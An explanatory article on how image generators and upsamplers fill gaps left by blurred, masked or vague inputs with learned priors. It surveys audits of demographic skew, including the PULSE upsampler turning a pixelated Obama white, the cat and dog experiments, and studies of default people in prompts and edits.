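# Whose priors fill the gaps when generative models complete underdetermined inputs

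## Why an incomplete image has many possible completions

Generative models produce images, text or sound after training on large collections of examples. People often give them inputs that leave much of the output open, such as a small blurred photograph to sharpen, a picture with a hole in it, a prompt of four words, or a recording that drops out for a second. Such an input is underdetermined, meaning that several different originals are compatible with it and the input alone is not enough to determine which one is right. The model still returns a full output, called a completion, and whatever fills the open part has to come from outside the input. This becomes a social question when the open part includes a person's skin colour, sex or age.

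Engineers have worked longest on the image version, where the basic ideas are also easiest to follow. Super-resolution, or upsampling, produces a detailed image from a small or blurred one. Inpainting fills in a missing or covered part. *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (Daras, Chung and colleagues, 2024) treats both as inverse problems, in which the engineer knows, at least roughly, how an original turns into an input and has to work backwards. In inpainting, the forward step from original to input multiplies each visible pixel by one and each hidden pixel by zero. A magnetic resonance scan that skips some measurements and a sound recording without its high frequencies have the same structure.

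### What shrinking an image destroys

In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021), Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues shrank photographs of faces by a factor of 32 in each direction. Each pixel of the small image stands for a block of 32 × 32 pixels in the original, so each colour channel has one value where it had 1,024. An eye 100 pixels wide becomes about three pixels wide.

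*Amortised MAP Inference for Image Super-resolution* (Sønderby, Caballero and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to two pixels and their average. If the average is 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), both pixels could be 0.5, or they could be 0.9 and 0.1, or any other pair that adds up to 1. Adding an amount to one pixel and subtracting it from the other leaves the average unchanged. The changes to an original image that leave the observed input exactly the same make up the null space. There is only one independent way to make such a change with two pixels and one average, but there are 1,023 with 1,024 pixels and one average.

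Every completion that fits a noise-free input therefore has two parts, which Gandikota and Chandramouli (2024), in *Text-guided Explorable Image Super-resolution*, write as

x̂ = A⁺y + (I − A⁺A)x̄

Here y is the small image, A is the shrinking operation, A⁺ is a standard rule for stretching the small image back to full size, and x̄ is the model's proposed image. The first term comes from the input, and the second keeps only the null-space part of the proposal. In the two-pixel example, with an input of 0.5 and a proposal of (0.8, 0.4), the first term is (0.5, 0.5). The proposal averages 0.6, and subtracting that from each pixel leaves (0.2, −0.2). The completion is therefore (0.7, 0.3), which averages to the input of 0.5, and the difference between the two pixels comes entirely from the model. Gualdrón-Hurtado and Jacome (2026), in *GSNR*, warn that common image models do not constrain the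 null-space part and can bias the result through it.

The more an image is enlarged, the more of the result the model has to supply. Baker and Kanade (2002), in *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them*, proved that the requirement to match the input gives less and less useful information as magnification rises. Their remedy, which they called hallucination, was an algorithm that recognised features of faces and printed letters and added detail to suit. Added detail can change what an image means, as a car licence plate in Bahat and Michaeli's *Explorable Super Resolution* (2019) shows. The true middle digit was 1, but a standard upsampler produced something a reader would probably take for 0. Bahat and Michaeli used their own editing tool to make versions with a 0, a 1 and an 8. All three shrank to exactly the same input and looked about equally convincing.

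Even a sharp photograph with no missing pixels can leave skin colour undetermined. A pixel's brightness is the amount of light falling on the skin multiplied by the share that the skin reflects. A brightness of 0.2 could therefore come from a reflectance of 0.4 in light of 0.5 or a reflectance of 0.2 in light of 1.0. Feng, Bolkart and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Racially Unbiased Skin Tone Estimation via Scene Disambiguation*, found that existing methods tended to reconstruct dark skin as lighter skin in dim light. The difficulty persisted in a later study by Schneider, Menezes and colleagues (2026), *True to Tone?*, which turned 827 photographs into 19,848 renderings of virtual humans and measured consistently larger colour errors for darker skin.

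### One step of Bayes' rule

If the input doesn't determine which candidate is the original, we need a way to rank them, and the usual framework is Bayesian. The prior is the set of probabilities that a system gives to possible originals before taking the input into account. The likelihood is how probable the observed input would be if a given original were true. Multiplying the two for each candidate and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the posterior, which is the probability of each original given the input.

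Suppose a system's prior favours a majority group by 4 to 1, and it receives a blurred face that would be twice as probable if the person belonged to the minority. Multiplying the prior odds of 4/1 by the likelihood ratio of 1/2 gives 2/1, so the majority still leads, with a posterior probability of two thirds. Only evidence stronger than 4 to 1 would make the minority more probable. Jalal and colleagues work through the same numbers with dogs as the majority and cats as the minority. They point out that if no blurred picture ever favours "cat" by more than 2 to 1, an algorithm that maximises accuracy will produce a dog every time, even when the original picture showed a cat. The arithmetic is sound, but one can dispute the 4 to 1 prior, which may describe a collection of training pictures better than it describes the people who use the system.

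A posterior gives the probabilities of the possible completions, and a model can use them to produce an output in several ways. With the 2-to-1 posterior and only two possible originals, choosing the most probable completion returns the majority face on every run. Posterior sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it returns the majority face in about two runs out of three and the minority face in the rest. Averaging all completions, weighted by probability, produces a blend that matches neither face.

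Many upsamplers produce that average unintentionally. Sønderby and colleagues explain that training a network to minimise the squared error of each pixel drives it towards the mean of all plausible answers, which for natural images is a blur. *Conditional Injective Flows for Bayesian Imaging* (2022) averaged 25 posterior samples and often got a blurry picture, although that average had the lowest expected error.

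The most probable completion is sharper, but Sønderby and colleagues note that it can change if the same pixels are described in another colour space. It can also be untypical. For random noise around mid-grey, the single most probable picture is a plain grey rectangle, which doesn't look like noise. For a similar reason, when there are many candidates, the most probable image need not come from the most probable group. Sønderby and colleagues suggest that sampling may be a better way to get plausible pictures, but it is less accurate. In the two-face example, choosing the most probable face is right 67% of the time, while sampling is right 56% of the time.

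### How a model comes to hold a prior

Engineers used to write priors by hand, such as a preference for smooth patches with few edges. *Unbiased Diffusion Variational Inversion via Principled Posterior Matching* (2026) notes that such rules are too crude to describe a face. Current systems learn their priors from pictures.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two competing neural networks. The generator turns random numbers, or in super-resolution a small image, into a picture. The discriminator receives both generated and real pictures and learns to tell them apart, and each update to the generator makes its pictures harder to distinguish from the real ones. In the version that Sønderby and colleagues analyse, this amounts to pulling the distribution of generated pictures towards that of the training pictures. The prior is spread through the generator's numerical settings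 rather than written in a table of probabilities, so the practical way to inspect it is to generate many pictures and count what they show. Sometimes a single error reveals it, as when the GAN built by Sønderby and colleagues upsampled a photograph of a snake into water. The result was wrong but plausible, and they remark that water is probably more common in the image distribution.

Diffusion models acquire a prior by learning to remove noise. In training, a program adds random noise to each picture in small steps until only noise remains, and a network learns to estimate the noise at each step. A good estimate also gives a direction from a noisy picture towards pictures that are more probable under the training collection. To generate a picture, the system starts from pure noise and follows these directions. To complete a photograph, it needs a second direction at each step, towards agreement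 with the input. Daras and colleagues show that adding the two directions follows exactly from Bayes' rule, with the first representing the prior and the second the likelihood. The second has no simple formula while the picture is still noisy. Most practical methods substitute projections, approximations and other heuristics, which *Provable diffusion-based posterior sampling for linear inverse problems via DDIM* (2026) lists, so a product that offers "posterior sampling" usually only approximates it.

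### Whose prior it is

The 4 to 1 ratio in the example depends first on the people who collect the data. According to Feng and colleagues, the most widely used statistical model of facial colour rests on scans of 200 white people. They ran their own network with different colour models and measured the error in skin tone as an angle. With the model of 200 white people, the error was 12 degrees for the lightest skin and 46 for the darkest. With a model they built from 54 scans, chosen to cover the full range of skin types, the errors were 12 and 18 degrees. Small, unbalanced collections are still in use. The face-capture system *WildCap* (2025) takes its diffusion prior from 48 people, of whom 33 were Caucasian, 9 African American and 6 Asian. In *Learning a Delighting Prior for Facial Appearance Capture in the Wild* (2026), two versions of one model trained on different data gave different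 skin tones until a later step corrected them. Discarding data also shapes a prior. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the company's filters for sexual images had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, and that loosening the filters reduced the resulting bias.

The engineers who choose the training objective and the sampling rule also influence how the gaps are filled. Jalal and colleagues tested *PULSE* (2020), an upsampler that searches for a realistic picture that shrinks back to the input, using a GAN whose training pictures were 80% dogs. *PULSE* turned 80% of cats into dogs and 2% of dogs into cats. Posterior sampling with the same training mix made about as many errors on cats as on dogs, so the data alone cannot explain the uneven errors of *PULSE*.

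The operator (the company that runs the system) can add a layer that users do not normally see. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that when someone sends ChatGPT a vague request for a picture, a language model expands it into a detailed prompt for DALL·E 3. People in early test images tended to be white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned the rewriting instructions to specify more varied people. It conceded that the new mix might not match the population of any particular region. This kind of expansion is still normal. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that develops "a basic prompt" into a finished image. For the successor, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports how often prohibited pictures got past the filters, but gives no figures on who appears when a prompt leaves that open.

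The user can also fill the gap. Gandikota and Chandramouli let people guide the upsampling of a face with a text prompt, and the wording changed the apparent age, gender or race of the result. When shrunk, every version still matched the same small image, with a typical error of about half a percent of the brightness range or less. Someone who types only "a high-resolution photograph of a face" leaves those choices to the other three parties.

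### Filling a gap and overriding the input

A system fills a gap when its completion agrees with the input, and overrides the input when its completion contradicts it. An upsampled picture can be tested directly by shrinking it and comparing the result with the input. Bahat and Michaeli built a component that makes any upsampler pass this test. It replaces the part of the output that the input determines and leaves the rest, the null-space part, unchanged.

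Even a heavily skewed system can pass this test on every input, because the test rejects only completions that the input rules out. The licence plate with the wrong digit passes. So does a majority face in the 4-to-1 example, even though the evidence leaned towards the minority, because the blur ruled out neither group.

Prompts allow no such mechanical check, so someone has to judge which details the words determine. Google misjudged this in February 2024, and paused its Gemini app's generation of people after the app produced inaccurate and offensive pictures. Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president responsible, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the app to show a range of people for requests such as football players. For these requests, the tuning filled a gap the prompt left open, but it also affected requests that clearly ruled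 out a range, such as those for some historical settings. OpenAI had already had a milder form of the problem with DALL·E 3, whose early prompt rewriting sometimes added people to scenes or gave human features to nonhuman things.

Whether an answer fills a gap or contradicts the evidence also depends on how much of the evidence the designers use. "Light skin in dim light" fills a gap when the input is only a cropped face, but it may contradict the lighting visible in the whole photograph, with its walls, windows and other faces. Most earlier methods worked from the crop. Feng and colleagues estimated the light from the full scene and combined this estimate with their balanced colour model. The combination improved on the best earlier method by 56% on a score that adds average error to unevenness across skin types.

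## How the PULSE upsampler turned a pixelated Obama into a white man

A group at Duke University built PULSE around the shrink-and-compare test. The university's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Makes Blurry Faces Look More Than 60 Times Sharper* (2020), described enlarging images by a factor of 64, from 16 × 16 pixels to 1,024 × 1,024, where earlier methods had stopped at a factor of eight. The researchers said nobody could use PULSE to identify people, because it generates faces that don't exist.

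On 19 June 2020 the programmer Denis Malimonov posted an easy-to-run version of PULSE called Face Depixelizer. The next day another Twitter user replied with a blocky picture of Barack Obama and the face the tool had made from it. Kurenkov (2020) reproduces the exchange in The Gradient's *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion*. The face had white skin, blue eyes and brown hair, according to The Register's *Once again, racial biases show up in AI image databases* (2020). Robert Osazuwa Ness, a machine learning scientist, ran the code himself to show that the result was real. He tried a photograph of himself and one of the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and both came out looking white. VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias* mentions outputs that gave Samuel L. Jackson blond hair and made Muhammad Ali white.

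### How PULSE searches for a face

PULSE uses StyleGAN, a face generator that NVIDIA had already trained on 70,000 photographs from Flickr, and does no training of its own. StyleGAN turns a list of 512 numbers, called a latent code, into a face. PULSE searches for a code whose face fits the blurred input.

The search starts from a random code. StyleGAN generates the face for that code, and the program shrinks the face to the size of the input and measures how far the two small images differ. *PULSE* calls this difference the downscaling loss. The program then works out which small change to the code would reduce the loss fastest, makes the change, and repeats the process for 100 steps, which takes about five seconds. The goal is a code z for which

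‖DS(G(z)) − y‖ ≤ ε

where G(z) is the face that StyleGAN makes from the code, DS is the shrinking operation, y is the blurred input and ε is a small tolerance.

Some codes produce distorted faces or no face at all, so PULSE has to limit its search to codes that produce realistic faces. The codes StyleGAN normally receives behave like 512 independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero. The squares of these 512 numbers nearly always add up to about 512, so almost all codes lie near the surface of a sphere with a radius of √512, or about 22.6. Earlier programs penalised improbable codes, which pulled the search towards the centre of the sphere, the single most probable point, even though hardly any codes lie near it. PULSE searches only the surface and treats all points on it as equally probable.

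In practice the Duke team had to loosen this rule. StyleGAN passes 18 identical copies of a processed code to the 18 layers of its image-making network, and with identical copies the search often found no matching face. The team let the copies differ and added a penalty that grows with the angles between them. PULSE can therefore produce somewhat more faces than StyleGAN would by itself, but they stay close to the faces StyleGAN would produce.

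### Why a white face can pass

A 16 × 16 input has only 256 pixels, and only a few of them cover a cheek. The loss compares only pixel colours, which depend on both skin tone and lighting, so a search that starts at a white face can match a darker input by dimming the light on the face. Neither the loss nor the penalty on the codes includes a term for matching the person's race.

The Obama picture may not have passed even this test. The first public version of the code returned a face at the end of the search even if it was outside the tolerance, a flaw the Duke team later corrected. The corrected program still found matching faces for most photographs of every group, so the test does little to prevent such results.

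The team's original evaluation could not have revealed the problem, because neither of its scores depended on whether the completed face resembled the person in the original. Forty people rated the pictures from 1 to 5 for quality, and those from PULSE scored 3.60, against 3.74 for real photographs. PULSE did better than the real photographs on an automatic score of naturalness. The test pictures came from CelebA HQ, a collection of portraits of celebrities, almost 90% of whom are white. Sachit Menon, one of the designers, who is Indian, told The Register that when he later tried the tool on himself, it often made him white. His co-author Alex Damian said that a more varied test set would have exposed the bias.

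The conference version of *PULSE* mentions a worry that GANs may fail to cover the full range of faces, but says the authors had seen no sign of this in practice. In the later version, they repeat the observation but concede that biased test data may explain it.

### The authors' explanation

The Duke team first responded with a note on the page where they published their code. They wrote that identifying a blurred person with *PULSE* was "impossible", and that *PULSE* produced white faces much more often than faces of people of colour. They thought the bias probably came from StyleGAN's training photographs, but allowed that there might be causes they did not know of.

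They then added a section on bias to the paper, along with a model card, which is a short standard form listing a system's intended uses, tests and known limits. In the card, they describe PULSE with StyleGAN as suitable only for an art project. They also argue that nobody can recognise a face from a very blurred picture, because many different faces shrink to the same one. This holds for someone who has only the pixels. But as Ness pointed out in Vice's *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI's Racial Bias Problem*, people could tell at once that the blurred picture showed Obama. They already knew his face, which gave them a much better prior than StyleGAN's.

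The section on bias considers four possible causes. The first is that StyleGAN might place the faces of people of colour in a sparse region of its code space, away from the sphere that PULSE searches. The team tried spheres of other sizes and saw no effect. They also suspected the search might miss suitable faces within its reach, but starting it from many random points made no apparent difference. They give no figures for either test.

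They do give figures for the third possible cause, that PULSE might more often find no match for people of colour. They took 100 photographs per group from FairFace, a collection balanced by race, and ran PULSE five times on each. It found a match for 79% of Black faces, 83% of white faces and between 87% and 90% of faces in every other group. White faces had the second-lowest rate, so failed searches cannot be the main explanation. These percentages count any face that fits the input, whatever race it appears to be, so they don't measure how often PULSE gets race right.

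The remaining explanation was StyleGAN itself. Salminen and colleagues had found that 72.6% of the faces it generates are white, 13.8% Asian, 10.1% Black and 3.4% Indian. The Duke team cited this count and concluded that any system built on StyleGAN would inherit the skew.

### Were the data alone to blame?

On 21 June, Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote publicly that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said PULSE made everyone look white because the Flickr photographs it learned from showed mainly white people, and that if the same system learned from pictures taken in Senegal, "everyone will look African". Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on ethical AI, replied the same day, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias."

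LeCun denied making such a reduction. In a 17-post thread, he wrote that bias can come from the data, a system's features, its architecture, its training objective and the way people deploy it. He maintained that PULSE's bias clearly came from the data. He also argued that data had become the main source of bias in general, because networks now learn the features that engineers used to design by hand.

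In a conference tutorial that month, quoted by VentureBeat, Gebru said that "fairness is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math". She wanted engineers to consider how people use computer vision to marginalise others. Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020) reports her complaint that many colleagues had accepted the need for diverse datasets and stopped there. She and LeCun were partly answering different questions, since he was explaining why the faces came out white and she was talking about what causes harm. The argument turned bitter, in part because LeCun had ended his thread by asking for a less emotional discussion. He left Twitter a week later, asking people to stop attacking Gebru and his other critics.

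LeCun had also written that biased results matter much more in a product than in an academic paper. Deborah Raji, who studies accountability in AI, objected in The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020) that research sets the norms for the engineers who build products. She called the failure to test PULSE on people of colour negligent. The team checked its results almost entirely on white faces, which supports her criticism, and training StyleGAN on more diverse faces would not have fixed that.

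Other critics disputed LeCun's narrower claim about PULSE. According to Clark (2020) in *Import AI 202*, the artist Mario Klingemann wrote that StyleGAN could produce diverse faces and that the Duke team's algorithm failed to capture them. Klingemann had put the same pixelated Obama through a different search of StyleGAN's codes and got more varied faces. He made only a handful of pictures, and Clark warns that his components differed slightly from those of PULSE. The Duke team's paper contains a possible reply. A freer search does seem to reach more diverse faces, but it can also make a face generator produce cats, so its results may not be realistic by StyleGAN's standard.

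In a post that The Gradient reproduces, El Mahdi El Mhamdi wrote that a system trained on the whole American population would make almost everyone look white if it minimised squared error, and that more people might look Black if it minimised absolute error. The training objective does matter, but in a simple case it has the opposite effect. Suppose 80% of the faces compatible with an input have a skin brightness of 0.8 and the other 20% have 0.3. Minimising squared error gives the average, 0.7, while minimising absolute error gives the median, 0.8, so the minority has no influence on the result.

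### The cat and dog experiment

Separating the effect of the data from that of the search requires a generator whose training mix is known and test pictures in the same proportions. To meet both conditions, Jalal and colleagues trained three generators of the StyleGAN family on different mixes of cats and dogs and matched the test photographs to each mix. They shrank the photographs to 8 × 8 pixels, ran PULSE on them, and used an image classifier to label each result as a cat or a dog. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

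| Cats in the training data | Cats turned into dogs | Dogs turned into cats | Cats among the originals | Cats among the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 101 of 125 | 10 of 500 | 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 160 of 500 | 179 of 500 | 50% | 52% |
| 80% | 1 of 500 | 123 of 125 | 80% | 99.5% |

The first row gives the error rates mentioned earlier, about 80% for cats and 2% for dogs. When cats were the majority, PULSE got 98% of dogs wrong but only one cat in 500, which Jalal and colleagues round up to 1%.

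LeCun was right that the data determine which group fares worse. Reversing the mix reversed the errors, and an even mix made them nearly equal. But PULSE did more than pass on the skew in its data. In the first row, cats made up 20% of the training pictures and the originals but only 5% of the results. Posterior sampling with the same generator and inputs kept their share at 18%, so most of the loss must come from the way PULSE searches.

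A further test rules out the possibility that the generator had failed to learn cats. Jalal and colleagues had the generator trained on 20% cats produce 200 pictures, 60 of cats and 140 of dogs, and used them all as originals, so the generator could make every one of them. PULSE turned 48 of the 60 cats into dogs, but only 4 of the 140 dogs into cats. This supports Klingemann's complaint about the algorithm. It also weakens the Duke team's argument from random starting points, because a search that favours the majority can do so from every starting point and miss faces the generator can make.

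The reason the search favours the majority so strongly is less clear. Jalal and colleagues point to their Bayesian argument, in which weak evidence always leads to the majority species. But PULSE doesn't calculate the probability of either species, and it doesn't always favour the majority so strongly. When the input was a single pixel, which reveals almost nothing about the species, the generator trained on 80% dogs produced cats for 70 of 625 inputs. A strict majority rule would have produced almost none. The experiment shows the effect of the whole search but doesn't separate the contributions of its parts.

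The results also change how one should read LeCun's remark about Senegal. A system that made everyone look African would be wrong about everyone who wasn't, just as the original was wrong about Obama. Matching the data to a population isn't enough either. The Verge gives the example of a dataset that reflects the British population and is therefore mostly white. A search like PULSE's could use that dataset and still produce a larger share of white faces than the British population has.

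The exact percentages do not carry over to faces, because human groups have disputed boundaries and are much harder to tell apart than cats and dogs. Jalal and colleagues showed PULSE's results on human faces, including Obama's, only as examples, but *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (2024) compared versions of PULSE trained on racially balanced and unbalanced sets of faces.

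## Skews found in inpainting and in pictures made from short prompts

More of the result comes from the model's prior when a model fills in a masked or cropped photograph, or works from a short prompt, than when it sharpens a blurred face. The blurred face still contains a faint trace of everything in the original, whereas a masked or cropped photograph contains nothing from the missing part and a short prompt is only a few words.

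In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2020) tested what clothing the image model iGPT adds to cropped portraits. iGPT predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and was trained without labels on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million web photographs. Steed and Caliskan took ten computer-generated portraits, five of women and five of men, cropped them below the neck, and had iGPT complete each one eight times. Of the 40 completions for women, 21 (52.5%) showed a bikini or a low-cut top. Of the 40 for men, 17 (42.5%) showed a suit or other career clothing, and three showed a bare chest or a low-cut top.

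The crops showed no clothing, so iGPT was filling a gap. It sampled each pixel from the probabilities it had learned, so a search like PULSE's can't be the cause. Steed and Caliskan suspect the cause is the sexualised portrayal of people, especially women, in web pictures. Bikinis are far rarer in daily life than in these completions, but without a count of how women dress in ImageNet, nobody can tell whether iGPT matched how often bikinis appear in its training data or exaggerated it. The test also used only five portraits of each sex, and Steed and Caliskan call it a qualitative case study.

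### Masked faces

Developers of inpainting systems have warned about demographic skew more often than they have measured it. *RePaint* (2022) warns that its method, which uses a ready-made diffusion model, might reflect the gender, age and ethnicity biases of the model's training pictures. *Towards Coherent Image Inpainting Using Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2023) shows an earlier method completing a photograph of a black-haired woman as a blonde. The paper links this to a known bias in CelebA-HQ, the collection of celebrity portraits that the Duke team used to test PULSE, and expects some bias to persist when the visible part contains too little information. The method filled a gap if the mask covered all her hair, but it overrode the input if some dark hair was still visible.

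More recent work mostly tests whether the completed face still looks like the same person. Santos, Santiago and Marques (2026), in *Face inpainting with Identity Preserving Latent Diffusion Models*, report that diffusion models often fail to keep a person's individual features. To fix this, they give the model more evidence by adding a numerical description of the face from a face recognition network. *When Diffusion Models Forget Who You Are* (2026) also found that methods with a reference for the person's face kept the likeness much better than generic inpainting. But a likeness score can't show whether a wrong face also has the wrong race or age.

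The closest thing to a demographic audit is *FairDeFace* (2025), which examined tools that anonymise photographs by generating a new face. It used an automatic classifier to compare the people before and after. Three such tools preserved the person's apparent race only about half the time, doing worst with Black faces and best with those of white women. They preserved sex in 77% to 84% of cases, least often for women and Asian people. These tools deliberately discard the original face, so they mostly invent the new one, though the rest of the photograph may constrain it. The exact rates are uncertain because classifier mistakes also count as changes.

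A prompt can state a person's race and still leave some of their appearance for the model to fill in. *Leveraging Diffusion Perturbations for Measuring Fairness in Computer Vision* (2023) masked out people in pictures and had Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, repaint them with a stated race. When the prompt contained "Asian", the results typically looked East Asian to the researchers, although the word also covers people from the rest of the continent.

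### Who appears when the prompt describes nobody

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested two commercial generators, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana) and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. The prompts were "a person, photorealistic" and three variants that began with "a human being", "an individual" and "someone". The two generators each produced 400 pictures per prompt, for a combined 3,200. Automated analysis classed more than 96% of the people from both generators as white. Gemini's pictures skewed towards women, and GPT Image's skewed towards men with lighter skin.

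The prompts did not exclude any group, so both systems were filling a gap. White people make up about 11% of the world's population by one estimate, and well under 96% of the population of the United States. Google's generator had this default two years after the Gemini app became notorious for the opposite error. Balestri tested both models through their APIs, and a consumer app that rewrites prompts first could give different results. OpenAI has released newer image systems since the test.

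Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) made the 11% estimate in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* by assigning each country's population to a broad racial group and using census figures for mixed countries such as the United States. They asked eight open generators, four Western and four Chinese, for a photorealistic portrait of "a person", and an automatic classifier labelled 1,000 faces from each generator.

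| Generator | Female | Black | Black, female and under 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 36.0% | 8.8% | 1.9% |
| Proteus | 3.0% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 17.2% | 13.9% | 0.6% |
| SANA | 95.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Hunyuan (Chinese) | 82.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen (Chinese) | 12.7% | 20.1% | 1.7% |
| Kolors (Chinese) | 46.2% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Wan2.1 (Chinese) | 47.2% | 20.0% | 6.4% |
| World population | 49.7% | 16.9% | 5.3% |

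Four generators produced mostly men and two mostly women, while Kolors and Wan2.1 came close to the real sex ratio. The skew in age was much more consistent across generators, with people aged 20 to 39 making up over 80% of the faces from six of them. More than 80% of the faces from Proteus, SANA and Kolors were white.

Checking one attribute at a time would miss part of the problem. Black people made up nearly as large a share of the faces Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced as they do of the world population, and 17% of its faces were female. But young Black women made up only 0.6% of all its faces, or about 4% of its Black faces, even though nearly everyone it drew was young. Multiplying the separate world shares for age, sex and race gives an estimate of 5.3% for young Black women. That estimate is probably too low because the population of sub-Saharan Africa is unusually young, so the real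 shortfall is likely to be larger.

Of the Chinese generators Wei and colleagues tested, Hunyuan produced about 90% Asian faces, but most of the others produced too many white ones. Writing the prompt in Chinese raised the white share for Hunyuan, Qwen and Wan2.1. It also cut the share of women in Kolors's pictures from 46.2% to 0.3%, although the Chinese wording was just as neutral. Prompts for a sad or fearful person shifted the results towards white, middle-aged men.

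### Jobs and activities

A prompt that names a job carries some information about sex, because many occupations employ more of one sex than the other, so the question is whether the generator exaggerates the difference. *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation* (2024), a survey of earlier audits, reports that models consistently produced pictures of men more often for professions. The largest test, *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), used 3,217 prompts about activities, places, objects and occupations and kept about 2.3 million pictures after filtering. The models produced pictures of men by default even for gender-neutral subjects and amplified existing gender norms. Larger models were not noticeably less biased.

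One cause of such exaggeration is guidance, the setting that makes a diffusion model follow its prompt more strongly. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, write the distribution that guidance aims for as

p(x) · p(y | x)ʷ

where p(x) is the probability of a picture without the prompt, p(y | x) is how well the prompt y fits that picture, and w is the guidance strength. Suppose men and women are equally common without the prompt, but "an engineer" fits each picture of a man twice as well as each picture of a woman. At w = 1 the model draws two men for every woman, and at w = 3 it draws eight. Real samplers only approximate this formula, but Kim and colleagues observed the same tendency in FLUX.2, a recent open model, where the skew grew as they raised the guidance strength.

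Some prompts have no obvious real-world figure to compare the pictures with. *GLEaN* (2026) collected more than 1,000 generated pictures for each of 40 prompts, and a classifier labelled 95.8% of the people for "a homeless person" as male, against 56.7% for "an activist". Calling the first figure an exaggeration would require knowing what share of homeless people are male in a particular country, and the prompt doesn't name one.

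Gender skews can remain even when the prompt states the person's sex. *Strike a POSE*, an audit from November 2026, prompted four open generators for women and men in the same 20 jobs. It found that the pictures presented women and men differently and showed men at work more often. The prompts left both details open, as the cropped portraits did for iGPT. Other models judged the pictures, and no humans checked their judgments. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) found that gender defaults also affect the objects around a person.

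Almost all this evidence treats gender as binary. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) found that only 6 of 36 papers considered more than two genders. Most audits also rely on software to label faces. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) instead used human raters, who also judged the generated people to be mostly young.

### Houses, weddings and food

Someone who asks for a picture of a wedding without naming a country leaves open the clothes, food, building and ceremony. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested how five open generators fill that gap. The researchers wrote prompts for 36 subjects, including houses, staple foods, clothing, religious rituals, and brides and grooms. They used each prompt with the name of one of six countries (China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States) and again with no country.

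They converted each picture into a list of numbers that summarises its content, grouped similar pictures into clusters, and measured how similarly two countries' pictures were spread across the clusters. The closest match was between pictures from prompts that named the United States and pictures from prompts that named no country, with a similarity of 0.892. China and Korea followed at 0.888, and Kenya and Nigeria at 0.864. These values are too close together for the ranking to mean much, but the match between the United States and no country held across all five models. In the published examples, the American and unlabelled versions of a couple, a chef and a farmer look almost identical.

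The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so this default greatly overrepresents it. The default may not be specifically American, because the test included no European, Latin American or Middle Eastern country, and a generally Western default would probably also have come out closest to the United States.

The default extends to historical period. Pictures of houses, landmarks and religious rituals looked traditional for most of the countries, but often modern for the United States and for prompts without a country. A user who asks for a house in Kenya or India may therefore get an old-fashioned one without mentioning a period.

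When the prompt names a country, a picture that shows the wrong custom contradicts the request. The published examples include Indian weddings in the wrong style, misidentified Korean dress, and Chinese scenes with Japanese features. They also include mistakes about American food and religious ritual, so these errors affect the default country too. Because the pictures were selected, they don't show how often each error occurs.

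The researchers also tried to correct the pictures by telling each model to make a picture represent a given country, and repeating the instruction five times. Ratings of quality and cultural accuracy from people in that country fell sharply, while a standard automatic score for agreement with the prompt stayed level or rose slightly. When asked to turn a scene into another country's style, the models often changed colours and added generic props. They kept American versions photographic but often rendered the others as drawings or paintings. People in the scenes frequently kept their original skin colour and features, which *Exposing Blindspots* counts as weak adaptation, though most users would want this for a photograph of a real person.

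There is less evidence on religious dress. Rituals and clothing were among the 36 subjects, but the main results don't report religious garments separately, and the clearest cases of missing bindis and headscarves come from upsampling.

### Edits that change more than the user asked for

An editing program receives a complete photograph and an instruction. The photograph already shows the person's skin colour, sex and age, so an unrequested change to any of them overrides the input. *New Job, New Gender?* (2024) established the method for testing this by combining 54 photographs with 228 neutral prompts and checking whether the person's apparent sex, skin tone or age changed.

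Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, applied a similar design to three recent open image editors. They chose 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two sexes and six age bands. Each editor applied 20 instructions to every portrait, for a total of 5,040 edits. The instructions asked for changes such as presenting the person as a senior executive or a cleaner, and none mentioned race, skin colour or sex. Two AI models compared each result with the original.

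They reported lighter skin in 62% to 71% of the pictures, depending on the editor. The rate was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for white people. A possible or clear change of race appeared in 14% of edits to Indian portraits and 1% of edits to white portraits.

Seo and colleagues had 30 people rate a sample of the pictures on a scale where 3 means no change in skin tone and higher numbers mean lighter skin. For unmodified prompts, the human averages were between 3.18 and 3.22, while the AI models' averages for the same pictures were between 3.46 and 3.64. People saw only about a third as much lightening, although they too saw significant differences between racial groups. Some of the lightening may also come from brighter lighting, which an executive portrait could plausibly have. As with the cropped faces discussed earlier, brightness alone doesn't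 show whether the lighting or the skin tone changed. Brighter lighting would help explain why white people's skin also became lighter, but it wouldn't make an Indian person look white.

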